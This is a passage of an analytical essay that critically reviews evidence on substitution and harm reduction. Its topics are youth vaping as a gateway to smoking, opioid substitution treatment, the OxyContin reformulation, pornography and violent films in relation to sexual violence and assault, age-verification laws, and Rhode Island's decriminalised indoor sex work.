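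These reviews confirm one another less than they appear to. The 21 reviews in Golder and colleagues list 323 studies in total, but only 90 are distinct, because some appear in as many as 16 reviews. The team rated 53 of its 56 reviews on all topics as low or critically low in quality. Kaur and colleagues rated the certainty of their own evidence as very low, partly because of signs of publication bias, yet concluded that it supports the gateway hypothesis. Their narrow range accounts for uncertainty within the data but not for traits that the original studies didn't measure.

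The main objection to the gateway reading is that those traits could explain the link between vaping and smoking. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to umbrella review looking at youth vaping*, the statistician Kevin McConway suggests that some teenagers simply take more risks of every kind, which would produce the same association in study after study. Ann McNeill, who studies tobacco addiction at King's College London, adds that her team found the link in reverse as well, with teenagers who had tried a cigarette more likely to vape later. A gateway from vaping to smoking cannot explain that reverse link, but the reverse link does not rule out a gateway.

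Adjusting for traits that predict both vaping and smoking weakens the link between them. In a study by Leventhal and colleagues, the odds ratio fell from 2.65 to 1.75 after the researchers adjusted for 14 such traits. Other researchers have listed at least 34, and most studies adjust for fewer than half of them.

A statistic called the E-value measures how strong the remaining unmeasured traits would have to be to explain the whole association:

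E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The relative risk (RR) is the risk of smoking among vapers divided by the risk among non-vapers, which is close to the odds ratio when few people start smoking. For an RR of 3, the E-value is 5.4, meaning that to explain away the link, a hidden trait would have to be associated with a 5.4-fold difference in both vaping and smoking, beyond everything already in the analysis. For an RR of 1.75, the E-value is 2.9, which a combination of friends' smoking, family habits and impulsiveness could plausibly reach. The Mental Elf cites a 2021 meta-analysis by Chan and colleagues as evidence that the estimates are not robust to such traits, but it bases this on a "relatively high" E-value, which would normally count in favour of a gateway effect.

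### Why do studies of individuals and populations disagree?

*Electronic cigarettes and subsequent cigarette smoking in young people* (Begh, Conde and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 126 studies of people aged 29 or under. At the individual level, vapers were more likely to start smoking in 28 studies. But at the population level, youth smoking tended to fall as e-cigarettes became more available and to rise where governments restricted them. The reviewers rated the evidence at both levels as very low certainty.

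The two results are compatible because the studies make different comparisons. A study of individuals compares teenagers who vape with teenagers who don't, and these groups already differed before any of them vaped. A study of populations compares smoking rates with and without vapes on the market, so it also counts teenagers who never smoke because they vape.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 teenagers are at high risk of smoking and 800 are at low risk. Without vapes, half of the high-risk group and 4% of the low-risk group would take up cigarettes. Now suppose vapes go on sale, 100 high-risk and 50 low-risk teenagers use them, and vaping keeps ten of the high-risk vapers from taking up cigarettes.

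| Group | Teenagers | Smoke without vapes on sale | Smoke with vapes on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk, vape | 100 | 50 | 40 |
| High risk, don't vape | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Low risk, vape | 50 | 2 | 2 |
| Low risk, don't vape | 750 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 132 | 122 |

Of the 150 vapers, 42 (28%) smoke, compared with 80 (just over 9%) of the 850 others. Vapers are about three times as likely to smoke, even though vaping has reduced the number of smokers by ten. A researcher who could separate the high-risk teenagers from the rest would see the benefit, but surveys measure risk imperfectly.

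Population trends can also mislead. Smoking among teenagers was already falling in many countries because of taxes, advertising bans and changing attitudes, and that decline could hide a small gateway effect from vaping. According to a figure cited by Golder and colleagues, 5.9% of American middle and high school students vaped in 2024. If vaping turned one in ten of them into smokers, the youth smoking rate would rise by only about 0.6 percentage points.

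If vaping led many teenagers to smoke, the effect should have been easier to see in smoking rates. Smoking among American teenagers kept falling as vaping rose to its peak in 2019. Foxon and Niaura built a simple simulation in which smoking declined at its rate from about 2009 and a share of the increase in vaping turned into smoking. Even with that share set to zero, the simulation predicted more smoking than surveys found. This is consistent with vapes diverting some teenagers from cigarettes, but the comparison assumes that smoking would otherwise have kept declining at the old rate.

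The same paper also reanalysed data on 6,824 Americans aged 12 to 17, most of whom had never smoked. It used a method that combines many decision trees and, unlike the usual regressions, doesn't assume a fixed shape for the relationships between variables. Among teenagers who had already smoked, vaping led to about two fewer days of smoking a month. Among those who had never smoked, the effect was less than one day in either direction, and the authors conclude that the gateway effect from vaping to smoking disappears.

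That conclusion goes too far for people who had never smoked. If vaping caused an extra 5% of them to become regular smokers, smoking ten days a month, the average effect would still be only half a day a month. Like a regression, the method also cannot adjust for shared traits that the survey left out.

Some researchers give the studies of individuals more weight. In a letter to the journal criticising Begh and colleagues, Sam Egger and Martin McKee called such studies one of the best non-randomised designs for establishing cause. Glantz calls the letter devastating in *The evidence for the ecig gateway to smoking keeps piling up*, where he pools the studies that Begh's team had declined to pool and finds an odds ratio of 3.07. He argues that similar results across so many studies make the link more credible, and compares the demand for proof of causality to an old tobacco industry tactic.

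Hartmann-Boyce, Begh and colleagues replied in *Response to comment from Egger and McKee* that repeating a design also repeats its flaws. They favour triangulation, which means comparing designs with different weaknesses and trusting a result more when the designs agree. Here the designs disagree, which is a reason to doubt the gateway effect but does not refute it. Stephen Burgess, a statistician at Cambridge, told the Science Media Centre that a causal explanation is plausible but that researchers will probably never prove it, because that would take a randomised trial.

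### Who pays for the research?

Researchers on both sides of the gateway dispute have relevant commitments, though neither side depends mainly on the tobacco industry. Golder and colleagues work at the University of York, the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine and a London hospital trust. BMJ Group (2025) names the policy research programme of Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research as their funder. The Bayesian review shares five of its seven authors with Goel, Shabil and colleagues (2024), *Safety, efficacy and health impact of electronic nicotine delivery systems (ENDS)*, a protocol whose listed affiliations include an Indian medical institute and the World Health Organization's South-East Asia office. India bans the sale of e-cigarettes, and the WHO campaigns for stricter rules on them. Glantz, a retired professor at the University of California, San Francisco,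 spent much of his career on tobacco control.

Begh and several of her co-authors also write the Cochrane review of vaping for adults. They work mainly at Oxford, University College London and American universities. Cancer Research UK funds the Cochrane review, with some support from US government agencies. Glantz calls these researchers e-cigarette advocates, but some in the group declare ties to a rival product. Peter Hajek, a Cochrane co-author, reported consultancy and research funding from Pfizer, which developed the stop-smoking drug varenicline.

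Some other research has closer industry ties. Foxon also works at Pinney Associates, a consultancy that has advised the vape maker Juul Labs. Of the 97 studies in the 2025 Cochrane review that reported their funding, 16 had support from tobacco or e-cigarette companies, according to CEBM. The reviewers checked whether those studies changed the pooled results and took this into account in their conclusions.

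### Taking flavoured vapes off the market

Restrictions on flavoured vapes provide natural experiments that don't depend on which teenagers choose to vape. Most young vapers use flavoured products, and several American states have banned their sale. Smoking should fall after a ban if vaping mainly leads people to cigarettes, and rise if vapes mainly replace cigarettes.

*Flavored e-cigarette sales restrictions and young adult tobacco use* (Friedman, Pesko and Whitacre, 2024) used survey data from 2016 to 2023 on 242,154 people aged 18 to 29 to compare states with and without restrictions. After states restricted flavored e-cigarette sales, daily vaping fell by 3.6 percentage points relative to other states, and daily smoking rose by 2.2 points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 3.4). These changes equal an 80% fall in daily vaping and a 22% rise in daily smoking, measured against average rates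 in 2018.

For every ten people who stopped vaping daily or never began, about six more smoked daily. With h as the yearly harm of daily smoking and l as that of daily vaping, the change in harm per 100 young adults is:

change in harm = 2.2h − 3.6l

The restrictions reduce harm only if l is more than 61% of h, a ratio few researchers on either side would accept. This calculation covers people in their twenties over a few years, so it leaves out any later benefit if fewer children started on nicotine.

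The study used the standard regression with state and year effects, which can mislead when states act at different times. To reduce this problem, *Comprehensive E-Cigarette Flavor Bans and Tobacco Use Among Youth and Adults* (2025) also uses a form of difference-in-differences that chooses comparison states by the synthetic control approach. It applies both methods to four national data sets. The bans reduced vaping among young adults by two to three percentage points but increased their smoking. They had no effect on either habit among people aged 25 and over.

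The same paper found signs of more smoking among younger teenagers, but this evidence is weaker because smoking in the states with bans was already following a different trend. *The Effect of E-Cigarette Flavor Bans on Tobacco Use* (Cotti, Courtemanche and colleagues, 2024) found that restrictions cut frequent and daily vaping among high school students by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. The shift to cigarettes was clearest at ages 18 to 20. Binge drinking and illicit drug use did not change, which makes a general difference in young people's risk-taking between states a less likely explanation.

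A rise in smoking after a vaping ban does not disprove the gateway hypothesis, that vaping leads some people to smoke, because some of the young adults who turned to cigarettes may have become dependent on nicotine through vaping. A 15-year-old who would never have smoked could start using nicotine through vaping, and five years later vaping could keep the same person away from cigarettes. A ban might then keep future teenagers from starting on nicotine while pushing some current users to smoke. Surveys that cover only a few years after a ban will mostly detect the harm to current users.

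### Methadone and buprenorphine

Opioid treatment avoids much of this problem with new users, because clinics offer it to people who are already dependent. Heroin acts on the brain's mu opioid receptors within seconds of an injection and wears off within hours. A dependent person then goes into withdrawal, with pain, vomiting and craving, and has to find another dose of unknown strength. An overdose kills by slowing breathing until it stops.

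Methadone activates the same receptors as heroin, fully but gradually. Patients swallow it once a day, usually at a clinic or pharmacy at first. At a steady dose, they feel little or no high and no withdrawal. The daily dose maintains their tolerance, so any heroin they take has a weaker effect. Buprenorphine activates the receptors only partly. Beyond a certain dose, its effect on breathing levels off, which makes an overdose less likely. It also binds more tightly than heroin and can push it off the receptors, so patients must wait until early withdrawal before taking the first dose.

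Two meta-analyses provide the main figures on deaths. *Mortality risk during and after opioid substitution treatment* (Sordo et al., 2017) combined 19 cohorts, with 122,885 people treated with methadone and 15,831 with buprenorphine. The table gives deaths per 1,000 people per year.

| Treatment and cause of death | In treatment | Out of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Methadone, all causes | 11.3 | 36.1 |
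| Methadone, overdose | 2.6 | 12.7 |
| Buprenorphine, all causes | 4.3 | 9.5 |
| Buprenorphine, overdose | 1.4 | 4.6 |

For methadone, there are about 25 fewer deaths a year per 1,000 people in treatment than out of it. Death rates are lower with buprenorphine, but this doesn't show that it is the better drug, because the two groups of patients came from different places and may have differed in health. Santo and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Opioid Agonist Treatment With All-Cause Mortality and Specific Causes of Death Among People With Opioid Dependence*, analysed cohorts with almost 750,000 people and found that the death rate in treatment was 47% of the rate outside it.

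The cohort studies compare time in treatment with time out of it, and people don't leave treatment at random. Someone who relapses, becomes homeless or goes to prison may drop out and then die for the same reason. The randomised trials are too small to measure deaths well. In a Cochrane review by Mattick and colleagues (2009), four trials of methadone with 576 patients gave a risk of death about half that of untreated patients, but the confidence interval ran from a tenth of the risk to more than double. The trials showed more clearly that methadone patients stayed in treatment longer and used less heroin. Since heroin use causes most of the overdoses, treatment very likely does reduce deaths, even if the cohort studies exaggerate by how much.

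The timing of deaths also suggests that treatment protects people, but that starting and stopping it can be dangerous. Santo and colleagues found that the death rate in the four weeks after people left treatment was about six times as high as during it. People lose tolerance quickly, so a heroin dose they used to take can kill them. The death rate was also about twice as high in the first four weeks on methadone as later in treatment, because doctors cannot be sure of a new patient's tolerance and methadone builds up over several days. They found no such increase with buprenorphine. Treatment could therefore do more harm than good if people stay for only a month, but it saves many lives if they stay for years.

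### The OxyContin reformulation

OxyContin, a brand of the opioid oxycodone, shows what can happen when an opioid that people already depend on becomes harder to use. Purdue Pharma introduced it in 1996 as a painkiller that released its dose over 12 hours. People discovered that crushing a tablet released the whole dose at once, and many snorted or injected the drug. In August 2010, to reduce harm, the company replaced the tablets in every state at the same time with a version that is hard to crush and turns to gel in water.

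Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, ranked states by the share of people who had misused OxyContin before 2010, according to a national survey. If the new tablets pushed people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where misuse had been common. Before 2010, heroin deaths had followed similar trends in states with high and low misuse, but soon afterwards they rose much faster in the high-misuse states.

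The researchers estimated that the reformulation could account for up to 80% of the threefold rise in heroin deaths after 2010. The rise was linked to misuse of OxyContin in particular, and general painkiller misuse did not explain the link. Every state changed at once, so the estimate avoids the problem of comparing early and late adopters. But it assumes that no other change in 2010, such as a growing heroin supply, hit the same states harder.

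The reformulation of OxyContin made the tablets harder to abuse, and misuse of the drug fell. Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, found that total deaths did not fall, because heroin deaths replaced deaths from prescription opioids. The harm may later have grown as suppliers began mixing fentanyl into heroin, exposing former OxyContin users to a far more dangerous drug than OxyContin.

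OxyContin had helped to create these heroin users. Wide prescribing and weak safeguards had introduced opioids to people who would probably never have tried heroin otherwise, so the drug acted as a gateway over a decade and as a substitute in the months after 2010. Removing it protected people who had not yet started using it but endangered existing users. Reformulating it might have turned out differently if methadone and buprenorphine had been easy to get, but few American counties had enough treatment places in 2010.

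### What successful substitutes have in common

Methadone, buprenorphine and vapes for adult smokers all meet the need that drives the harmful habit. Nicotine vapes help more smokers to quit than nicotine-free devices or slow-acting patches do. But the similarity to the original that makes a substitute work also makes people slow to give it up, and 70% of quitters still vape. Continued use is worth accepting when the substitute is much less harmful, as these products are. Swallowing a measured dose of methadone is far safer than injecting heroin of unknown strength, and inhaling vapour is far safer than inhaling smoke, though how much safer over a lifetime is still uncertain.

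Substitutes such as vapes and methadone also help most when the people who use them were already exposed to the greater harm. Methadone clinics admit only patients with opioid dependence, and supervised doses limit how much of the drug reaches anyone else. Shops that sell vapes cannot select their customers in this way, so researchers who agree that vaping benefits smokers still disagree about its net effect. US law requires makers of new tobacco products to show a benefit to the population as a whole, including nonsmokers.

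## Do pornography and violent entertainment reduce or increase real violence?

Methadone works because it meets the need that drives people to heroin. For pornography to prevent rape in the same way, rape would have to stem at least partly from a desire that pornography can satisfy, and scholars disagree about whether it does. *Pornography, Rape, and the Internet* (Kendall 2006) explains that much feminist scholarship treats rape as an act of power, not lust. The legal scholar Richard Posner, whose theory Kendall adopts, argued that pornography has two opposing effects. It arouses men, which could make some of them more willing to use force, but it also accompanies masturbation and consensual sex, which could leave them with less desire to act on. On this theory, pornography would reduce rape only if the second effect were larger than the first.

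Critics expect harm for several reasons. *The relationship between pornography use and sexual violence in Australian men* (Dowling and Doherty, 2025) describes theories in which viewers who repeatedly masturbate to violent scenes come to associate violence with pleasure, imitate behaviour that the scenes seem to reward, or learn a mental script in which consent hardly matters. Some feminist writers argue more broadly that pornography of any kind makes a whole society more tolerant of violence against women. Researchers can't test that claim by comparing viewers with non-viewers, because both groups live in the same society.

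Recorded sexual offences held steady or fell in Denmark, Sweden and Germany as pornography spread in the 1970s, and they later fell in Japan, Hong Kong and the Czech Republic. These trends seem to support pornography's defenders, but sex education, policing and attitudes to women were changing in the same years. Dowling and Doherty conclude that the trends alone cannot show that pornography prevents sexual violence.

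### The arrival of the internet

The internet made pornography cheap and private within a few years, and because the internet reached some places before others, researchers can treat its spread as a natural experiment. Kendall compared American states between 1998 and 2003, when the share of households online rose from 29% to 60% nationally, but from 24% to 64% in North Dakota and only from 28% to 47% in New Mexico. In a regression with state and year effects, a ten-percentage-point increase in internet access was associated with about 7.3% fewer reported rapes. He found no such link for other violent crimes or for property crimes.

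He controlled for age, income, policing, alcohol and home computers, among other things. In a simpler comparison without these controls, reported rapes fell by 4.7 per 100,000 people between 1995 and 2003 in the states that went online quickly and by 2.5 in the rest. From this he calculated that a rise of ten percentage points in internet access went with 17.5% fewer rapes. Adding the controls cut the estimate by more than half, and controls he lacked might have cut it further.

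Kendall offers two more findings as evidence that pornography was the cause. Arrests for rape fell significantly only among men aged 15 to 19, who mostly lived with their parents and had found pornography hardest to get. This fits Posner's theory, but teenagers with an internet connection may also have spent more evenings at home. Kendall found no similar pattern in arrests for homicide, which counts somewhat against the idea that more evenings at home explain the fall.

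He also divided the states into three groups by the ratio of young men to young women. In the 17 states with the highest ratios, a ten-point increase in access was associated with 15% fewer rapes, which he interprets as men turning to pornography where partners are scarce. The estimates for the other two groups were increases of 2.9% and 11.5%, neither statistically significant. But if pornography replaces rape, rapes should still have fallen in those states, only by less.

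Bhuller, Havnes and colleagues (2013), in *Broadband Internet*, found the opposite in Norway. Because funding was limited, a public programme installed broadband access points in some places earlier than others between 2000 and 2008. The researchers used this rollout as an instrumental variable for internet use. Where more people went online, reports, charges and convictions for rape and other sex crimes rose substantially.

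They describe three ways in which the internet could raise recorded sex crime:

- Victims may find it easier to report offences. This is the reporting effect.
- Potential offenders and victims may meet more often, for example through online contacts. The researchers call this a matching effect.
- The internet may make some people more likely to offend, possibly through pornography. They call this the direct effect.

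In the working-paper version, Bhuller, Havnes and colleagues (2012) used data on individual reporting, police investigations, charges and convictions to separate these explanations. They found no sign that reporting explained the rise, and concluded that the direct effect was positive and more than negligible. The rise in convictions supports this, since weak new complaints would have produced few convictions, but it doesn't prove it, because courts can only convict in cases that somebody reports. The evidence for a link to pornography is weaker still, because the researchers infer it from internet use.

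The size of the estimate is also hard to believe. Good Authority, a political science site, published a commentary on an earlier version of the paper, which estimated that each extra percentage point of internet use went with 0.14 more rapes per 100,000 people. Internet use in Norway rose by roughly 50 points, so the internet would have caused seven rapes per 100,000, about half the recorded rate of roughly 15. This calculation assumes that each of the 50 points had the same effect, which an instrumental-variable estimate does not guarantee.

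A third comparison comes from Germany, where fast internet ran over copper telephone lines and did not work for households more than 4,200 metres from the nearest exchange. Engineers had chosen the exchange sites in the 1960s, when distance did not affect phone calls. André Nolte compared small towns just inside and outside the limit, and reached different results in two versions of the same study.

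In the earlier version, *Sex Crime, Murder, and Broadband Internet Expansion*, Nolte (2016) estimated that broadband reduced sex crime within a town, mainly because recorded sexual abuse of children fell, but the estimate for all sex crime was not statistically significant. In neighbouring towns, rape and child abuse rose significantly. Such a spillover is possible because offenders often travel and the average German municipality has a radius of only about three kilometres. If the spillover was real, harm had moved from one town to the next, and the neighbours were a poor comparison group, because rising crime there would make the towns with broadband look better than they were. Nolte estimated that total sex crime would have been 9.2% lower without broadband, though much of the difference consisted of offences involving illegal pornography, over 90% of which depicted children.

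A year later, Nolte (2017) concluded in *The Internet Effects on Sex Crime and Murder* that broadband reduced child sexual abuse and had no effect on rape. He found weak evidence that broadband had increased reporting. If it did, abuse fell by more than the recorded figures show. The abstract and introduction of this version do not mention neighbouring towns.

Like the Norwegian estimate, this one is implausibly large. Each extra percentage point of households with access to broadband was associated with 0.059 fewer cases of child sexual abuse per 10,000 people. Access rose from zero to about 84%, which implies about five fewer cases per 10,000. But police recorded only about one case per 10,000 both before and after broadband arrived. If the estimate held everywhere, abuse would have risen sixfold without broadband. Even with the smallest of his significant estimates, 0.023, it would have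 almost tripled.

The German, Norwegian and American results are therefore less informative than their designs suggest. They differ in direction, and two imply effects too large to be credible across a whole country. All three also measure the effects of internet access, which brought dating sites, chat rooms and new ways of spending an evening along with pornography.

### The YouTube outage of 2018

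A more direct claim about pornography comes from a much shorter event, a worldwide YouTube outage between 9pm and 11pm Eastern time on 16 October 2018. *When You Can’t Tube… Impact of a Major YouTube Outage on Rapes* (Gibbons and Rossi, 2020) uses reports from 295 American police departments covering 6.4% of the population. These departments recorded an average of 6.5 rapes a day, and about five more than expected in the 24 hours from the start of the outage.

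The rise in rape came after YouTube returned rather than during the two-hour outage, which suggests that having nothing to watch was not the cause. Theft, assault, and drug and alcohol offences did not change significantly. Traffic to Pornhub, the largest pornography site, had jumped during the outage, so Gibbons and Rossi concluded that pornography was the most likely cause.

The evidence for this is thin. It rests on one day and about five cases, and nobody knows whether the offenders had watched pornography that evening. Of the 117 Tuesdays in the data, four had more reported rapes than the day of the outage, with no known cause. About two-thirds of the police departments reported no rapes in 27 months, so the daily count comes from relatively few places. Even with changes in other crimes ruled out, the high count that day could be due to chance rather than pornography.

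### Violent and non-violent pornography

Studies of individuals can measure what people watched, which the internet studies could not. Dowling and Doherty surveyed 1,915 heterosexual men aged 20 to 45 for the Australian Institute of Criminology. They asked how often the men had deliberately watched pornography more than a year earlier, and whether they had committed sexual violence in the past 12 months. Sexual violence included unwanted touching and kissing, pressure, threats and rape, and 12.7% of the men reported at least one of these.

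| Earlier viewing | Committed sexual violence in the past year | After adjustment for other factors |
|---|---|---|
| No pornography | 10.1% | 12.4% |
| Any pornography | 13.1% | 13.2% |
| No violent pornography | 7.6% | 12.2% |
| Violent pornography | 19.1% | 13.8% |

Men who had watched violent pornography were more than twice as likely as other men to have committed sexual violence. Most of that gap disappeared after adjusting for earlier sexual violence, self-control, abusive friends and relatives, and other characteristics, and the remainder was not statistically significant.

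How often the men watched violent pornography made a clearer difference. After adjustment, the probability of sexual violence rose from 11.5% among men who never watched it to 20.6% among those who watched it several times a day, a significant trend of about 1.3 percentage points for each step on a seven-point scale. For pornography in general, frequency made no significant difference, and the estimated probability fell slightly as viewing rose.

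The figure for the heaviest viewers is uncertain because only about 20 men said they watched violent pornography several times a day. The researchers fitted a smooth trend to all the men, so the estimate for that small group depends mostly on data from the others. By a rough calculation, if the entire trend were causal and no man watched violent pornography, the share of all men committing sexual violence would fall from 12.7% to 11.5%. That drop is about one offender in eleven, which is a considerable amount of harm even though the effect on each man is small.

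The trend may not be causal. The men reported everything at one time, and some may have hidden or misremembered what they did. In one of the two panels that supplied participants, only 2.2% completed the survey. "Violent pornography" included both recordings of real abuse and consensual scenes of bondage, which could have very different effects. Controlling for a man's earlier violence could also remove part of pornography's effect, if pornography had contributed to that violence.

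Dowling and Doherty also tested the confluence model, a theory by the psychologist Neil Malamuth and colleagues. It holds that men are most dangerous when they combine a detached, promiscuous approach to sex with hostility towards women, and that pornography worsens both in men who already have them. These attitudes explained a little under half of the link between frequently viewing violent material and sexual violence. They explained more than half of the link among men with no history of sexual violence, but none of it among men with a history. The model predicts that pornography influences high-risk men most, so this result supports it only in part.

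Reviews of earlier research mostly find a similar difference between kinds of pornography. In 2016, Paul Wright and colleagues pooled surveys and found a small but significant link between pornography use and sexual aggression. In 2022, Christopher Ferguson and Richard Hartley found no link for non-violent pornography and a small one for violent pornography. After they corrected for publication bias, the second link fell just below the size they considered meaningful in practice. A 2019 review of research on sex offenders found no clear link between pornography use and recorded offending overall, although pornography might predict reoffending among those at high risk.

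In laboratory experiments, researchers assign volunteers at random to watch pornography or something else and then measure aggression. In 1995, Mike Allen and colleagues pooled such experiments and found that pornography increased aggression, especially when it was violent. In a later review, Ferguson and Hartley also found positive average effects, but these were not statistically significant. For ethical reasons, researchers cannot measure sexual violence itself, so they measure attitudes, stated intentions or non-sexual aggression shortly after viewing.

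Kendall adds that these experiments leave out the mechanism his theory depends on. Volunteers in a laboratory become aroused and then fill in a questionnaire, whereas men at home usually masturbate. If pornography prevents some rapes by satisfying desire, these experiments would measure only the arousal. But surveys do cover men who watch pornography at home, and they have not shown that those who watch more commit less sexual violence.

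### Violent films and catharsis

Research on violent films shows more clearly how entertainment can reduce violence, and the reduction does not depend on satisfying an urge. *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?* (Dahl and DellaVigna, 2009) compared daily cinema audiences in the United States from 1995 to 2004 with the assaults police recorded on the same days. Blockbusters differ greatly in how violent they are, so the audience for strongly violent films ranged from close to zero on some weekends to 12 million on others.

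| Time of day | Change in assaults per million viewers of strongly violent films | Per million viewers of mildly violent films |
|---|---|---|
| 6pm to midnight | −1.3% | −1.1% |
| Midnight to 6am | −1.9% | −2.1% |

Non-violent films had no significant effect at these times. The researchers controlled for the season, weather and popular television programmes. They also predicted each weekend's audience from the following weekend's, because audiences shrink at a fairly regular rate. This reduces the risk that something on a particular day, such as heavy rain, both filled cinemas and kept people from fighting. They estimated that violent films prevented about 1,000 assaults on an average weekend.

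Violent films reduce assaults in the evening because they attract young men, who commit a large share of assaults, and occupy them while the film is on. Dahl and DellaVigna call this voluntary incapacitation. It doesn't explain the fall after midnight, when the audience had gone home. Catharsis could, if watching a fight released the urge to start one, but Dahl and DellaVigna think lower alcohol consumption is more likely. Cinemas did not serve alcohol, and a man who spends the evening at a film drinks less than he would in a bar. The largest falls were in assaults involving alcohol or drugs and in those by offenders just over the legal drinking age, which fits this explanation. Films that appealed to young men also reduced assaults even after accounting for how violent the films were.

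Their model explains why the laboratory and the cinema can give opposite answers. In simplified form:

effect of a violent film = violence after the film − violence after what the viewer would have done instead

In Dahl and DellaVigna's data, violent films appeared to cause more violence than non-violent films shown to the same kind of audience, but the benefit of keeping people occupied was larger. Suppose that 100,000 young men would commit nine assaults on an ordinary night out, five after a comedy and six after a violent film. A laboratory experiment comparing the two films would find that the violent one causes one extra assault, while a study of cinema audiences would find that it prevents three, because most of its viewers would otherwise have gone out.

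The benefit depends on what the entertainment replaces. A study by Daniel Rees and Kevin Schnepel found that crime rose in towns that hosted college football games, where spectators often drink. *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?* tracks crime for at most three weeks after each film, so it cannot rule out a slow effect from years of watching violence. The average effect may also hide differences between places. *Advertising, Movies and Crime*, a seminar abstract, reports that violent crime fell after violent films in some local markets, rose in others and did not change significantly in the rest.

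Experiments designed to test catharsis have mostly found evidence against it. It was a leading theory among psychologists until about 1960, but Dahl and DellaVigna note that laboratory studies since then have found that violent scenes tended to arouse viewers or lead them to imitate the violence. In a 2002 experiment on anger, Brad Bushman had 600 students insulted by someone they believed was another participant. Some then hit a punching bag while thinking about that person, others hit it while thinking about getting fit, and a third group sat quietly. Afterward, the students could blast loud noise at the person who had insulted them. Those who had thought about the person while punching were the angriest and most aggressive, and those who had sat quietly were the least aggressive.

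This result is about anger, and sexual desire does subside for a time after orgasm, so it can't rule out the kind of satisfaction Posner had in mind. But punching while imagining an attack on a particular person made students more aggressive than punching with something else in mind. Violent pornography may be closer to rehearsing an attack than to a harmless release, which would fit the difference between violent and non-violent material in the surveys.

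Pornography is also unlikely to reduce violence by keeping people occupied, as films do. A cinema visit fills much of a Friday or Saturday evening, when assaults are common, and keeps people out of bars. Pornography takes far less time. In the browsing data that economists used to study recent American laws, even the heaviest third of users spent an average of 37 minutes a week on adult sites, excluding private browsing. If pornography prevents rape, it must do so mainly by satisfying desire.

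### Age-verification laws

Restrictions on pornography could provide the next test. Since 2023, 25 American states have required pornography sites to check that visitors are adults, usually through an identity document or a credit card. Pornhub responded by blocking everyone in most of these states. Its largest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws and stayed open.

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, measured what users did after their state lost access to Pornhub. They had browsing records from about 550,000 adults, whose location they knew even when a virtual private network (VPN) disguised it. They compared devices in each state that lost access with devices in states that had not yet lost it or never did, from 16 weeks before the block to eight weeks after. Before the block, users spent an average of 4.68 minutes a week per device on the 25 largest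 adult sites.

| What happened to the time | Minutes per device per week | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on sites that never restricted access | 2.29 | 49% |
| Continued on restricted sites, mostly through VPNs | 1.41 | 31% |
| Moved from restricted sites to unrestricted ones | 0.49 | 10% |
| Ended | 0.49 | 10% |

Time on Pornhub fell by 54%, but Brown and colleagues found that total time across Pornhub and more than 200,000 other adult sites fell by about 8%. They found no meaningful shift to obscure sites outside the top 25. A study that looked only at Pornhub would have greatly overstated the effect of the laws.

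The data leave out browsing in private windows, and 87% of the devices were desktop computers, although people mostly watch pornography on their phones. They also leave out anyone under 18, the group the laws are meant to protect. The indirect evidence on minors is mixed. People aged 18 to 24 cut their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs. But viewing on desktop computers fell more in households with children than in those without, which might mean some children lost access.

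A 10% fall in viewing is too small for us to learn much about its effect on sexual violence. Suppose the Australian trend were entirely causal, so that ending violent pornography would remove about 9% of offenders. If the laws cut violent viewing by 10%, as they did other viewing, they would remove about 0.9% of offenders. Suppose also that the states with laws and the states without them each record a total of 47,000 rapes a year, about half of the 93,433 reported nationally in 2003. If we compared how the two groups changed from one year before the laws to one year after, random variation alone would give a margin of error of about 1.8% in either direction, twice the expected effect.

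Real data would be noisier, because crime also follows local trends that differ between states. A small rise in reporting could hide the expected fall. Kendall cites survey data in which 58% of rapes went unreported. If the share reported rose from 42% to 42.5%, recorded cases would increase by 1.2%, more than enough to cancel the expected fall.

The laws would give an even less precise estimate of the effect of pornography itself. Researchers would have to divide any change in crime by the 10% change in viewing, which multiplies the error by ten. Even in the idealised example, the estimated effect of removing all pornography would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way, wide enough to include both a substantial increase in rape and a substantial fall.

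The people who stopped watching may also have been casual viewers whom pornography had affected little, since heavy users have the most reason to install a VPN or find another site. Any benefit from delaying children's first exposure would take years to appear in crime figures. If researchers found no change in sexual violence after these laws, they would have learned little about whether pornography causes or prevents it.

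Restrictions can move people between sites, as the age-verification laws did, and that may matter for the people on screen. Earlier, Pornhub removed all videos from unverified users after press reports of child abuse material, and part of its audience went to competing sites, according to research that Brown and colleagues cite. Brown and colleagues did not study how the age-verification laws affected performers. Any estimate of pornography's net effect would have to include harm to the people who appear in it, such as those filmed without consent, as well as any change in viewers' behavior.

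## Does a legal sex trade reduce rape or trafficking?

If men commit rape partly because of unmet desire, paid sex is a much closer substitute than pornography. Laws that make it easier or harder to buy sex are therefore the most direct test of whether an easier outlet reduces sexual violence. If legal access to paid sex doesn't reduce rape, an AI companion is unlikely to do so. Even if it does, an AI companion might make no difference, because it offers much less.

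The sex trade also needs people to sell sex, and traffickers force some of them into it. A legal trade could protect some women from rape while exposing others to it, which would displace the harm rather than reduce it.

### Rhode Island, 2003 to 2009

In May 1980 Rhode Island changed its prostitution law to speed up cases against street workers. The change reduced street soliciting from a felony to a misdemeanour and deleted the words that made prostitution itself a crime. Police went on arresting massage parlour workers, usually for "loitering for indecent purposes". In 2003 a defence lawyer, Michael Kiselica, persuaded a judge that the remaining law did not cover sex sold indoors. Indoor sex work stayed legal until the state banned it again in November 2009.

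Cunningham and Shah (2018), in *Decriminalizing Indoor Prostitution*, treated the ruling as a natural experiment and found that the indoor market grew, reported rapes fell by 30% and gonorrhoea among women fell by more than 40%. An earlier version, Cunningham and Shah (2014), found similar declines, with 824 fewer reported rapes and 1,035 fewer cases of gonorrhoea among women from 2004 to 2009. That is about 137 fewer reported rapes a year in a state of roughly a million people.

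The evidence that the market grew is fairly good. Massage parlours placed an average of 6.2 advertisements a week in Providence's main listings paper before the ruling and 12.5 after it, while restaurant advertisements rose only from 17.3 to 18.7. Prices that customers reported on a review website fell by about 15% relative to other places, which suggests that supply grew faster than demand. Prostitution arrests also fell, from 381 a year to 275, but Rhode Island's fall was not unusual when Cunningham and Shah ran the same analysis on every other state.

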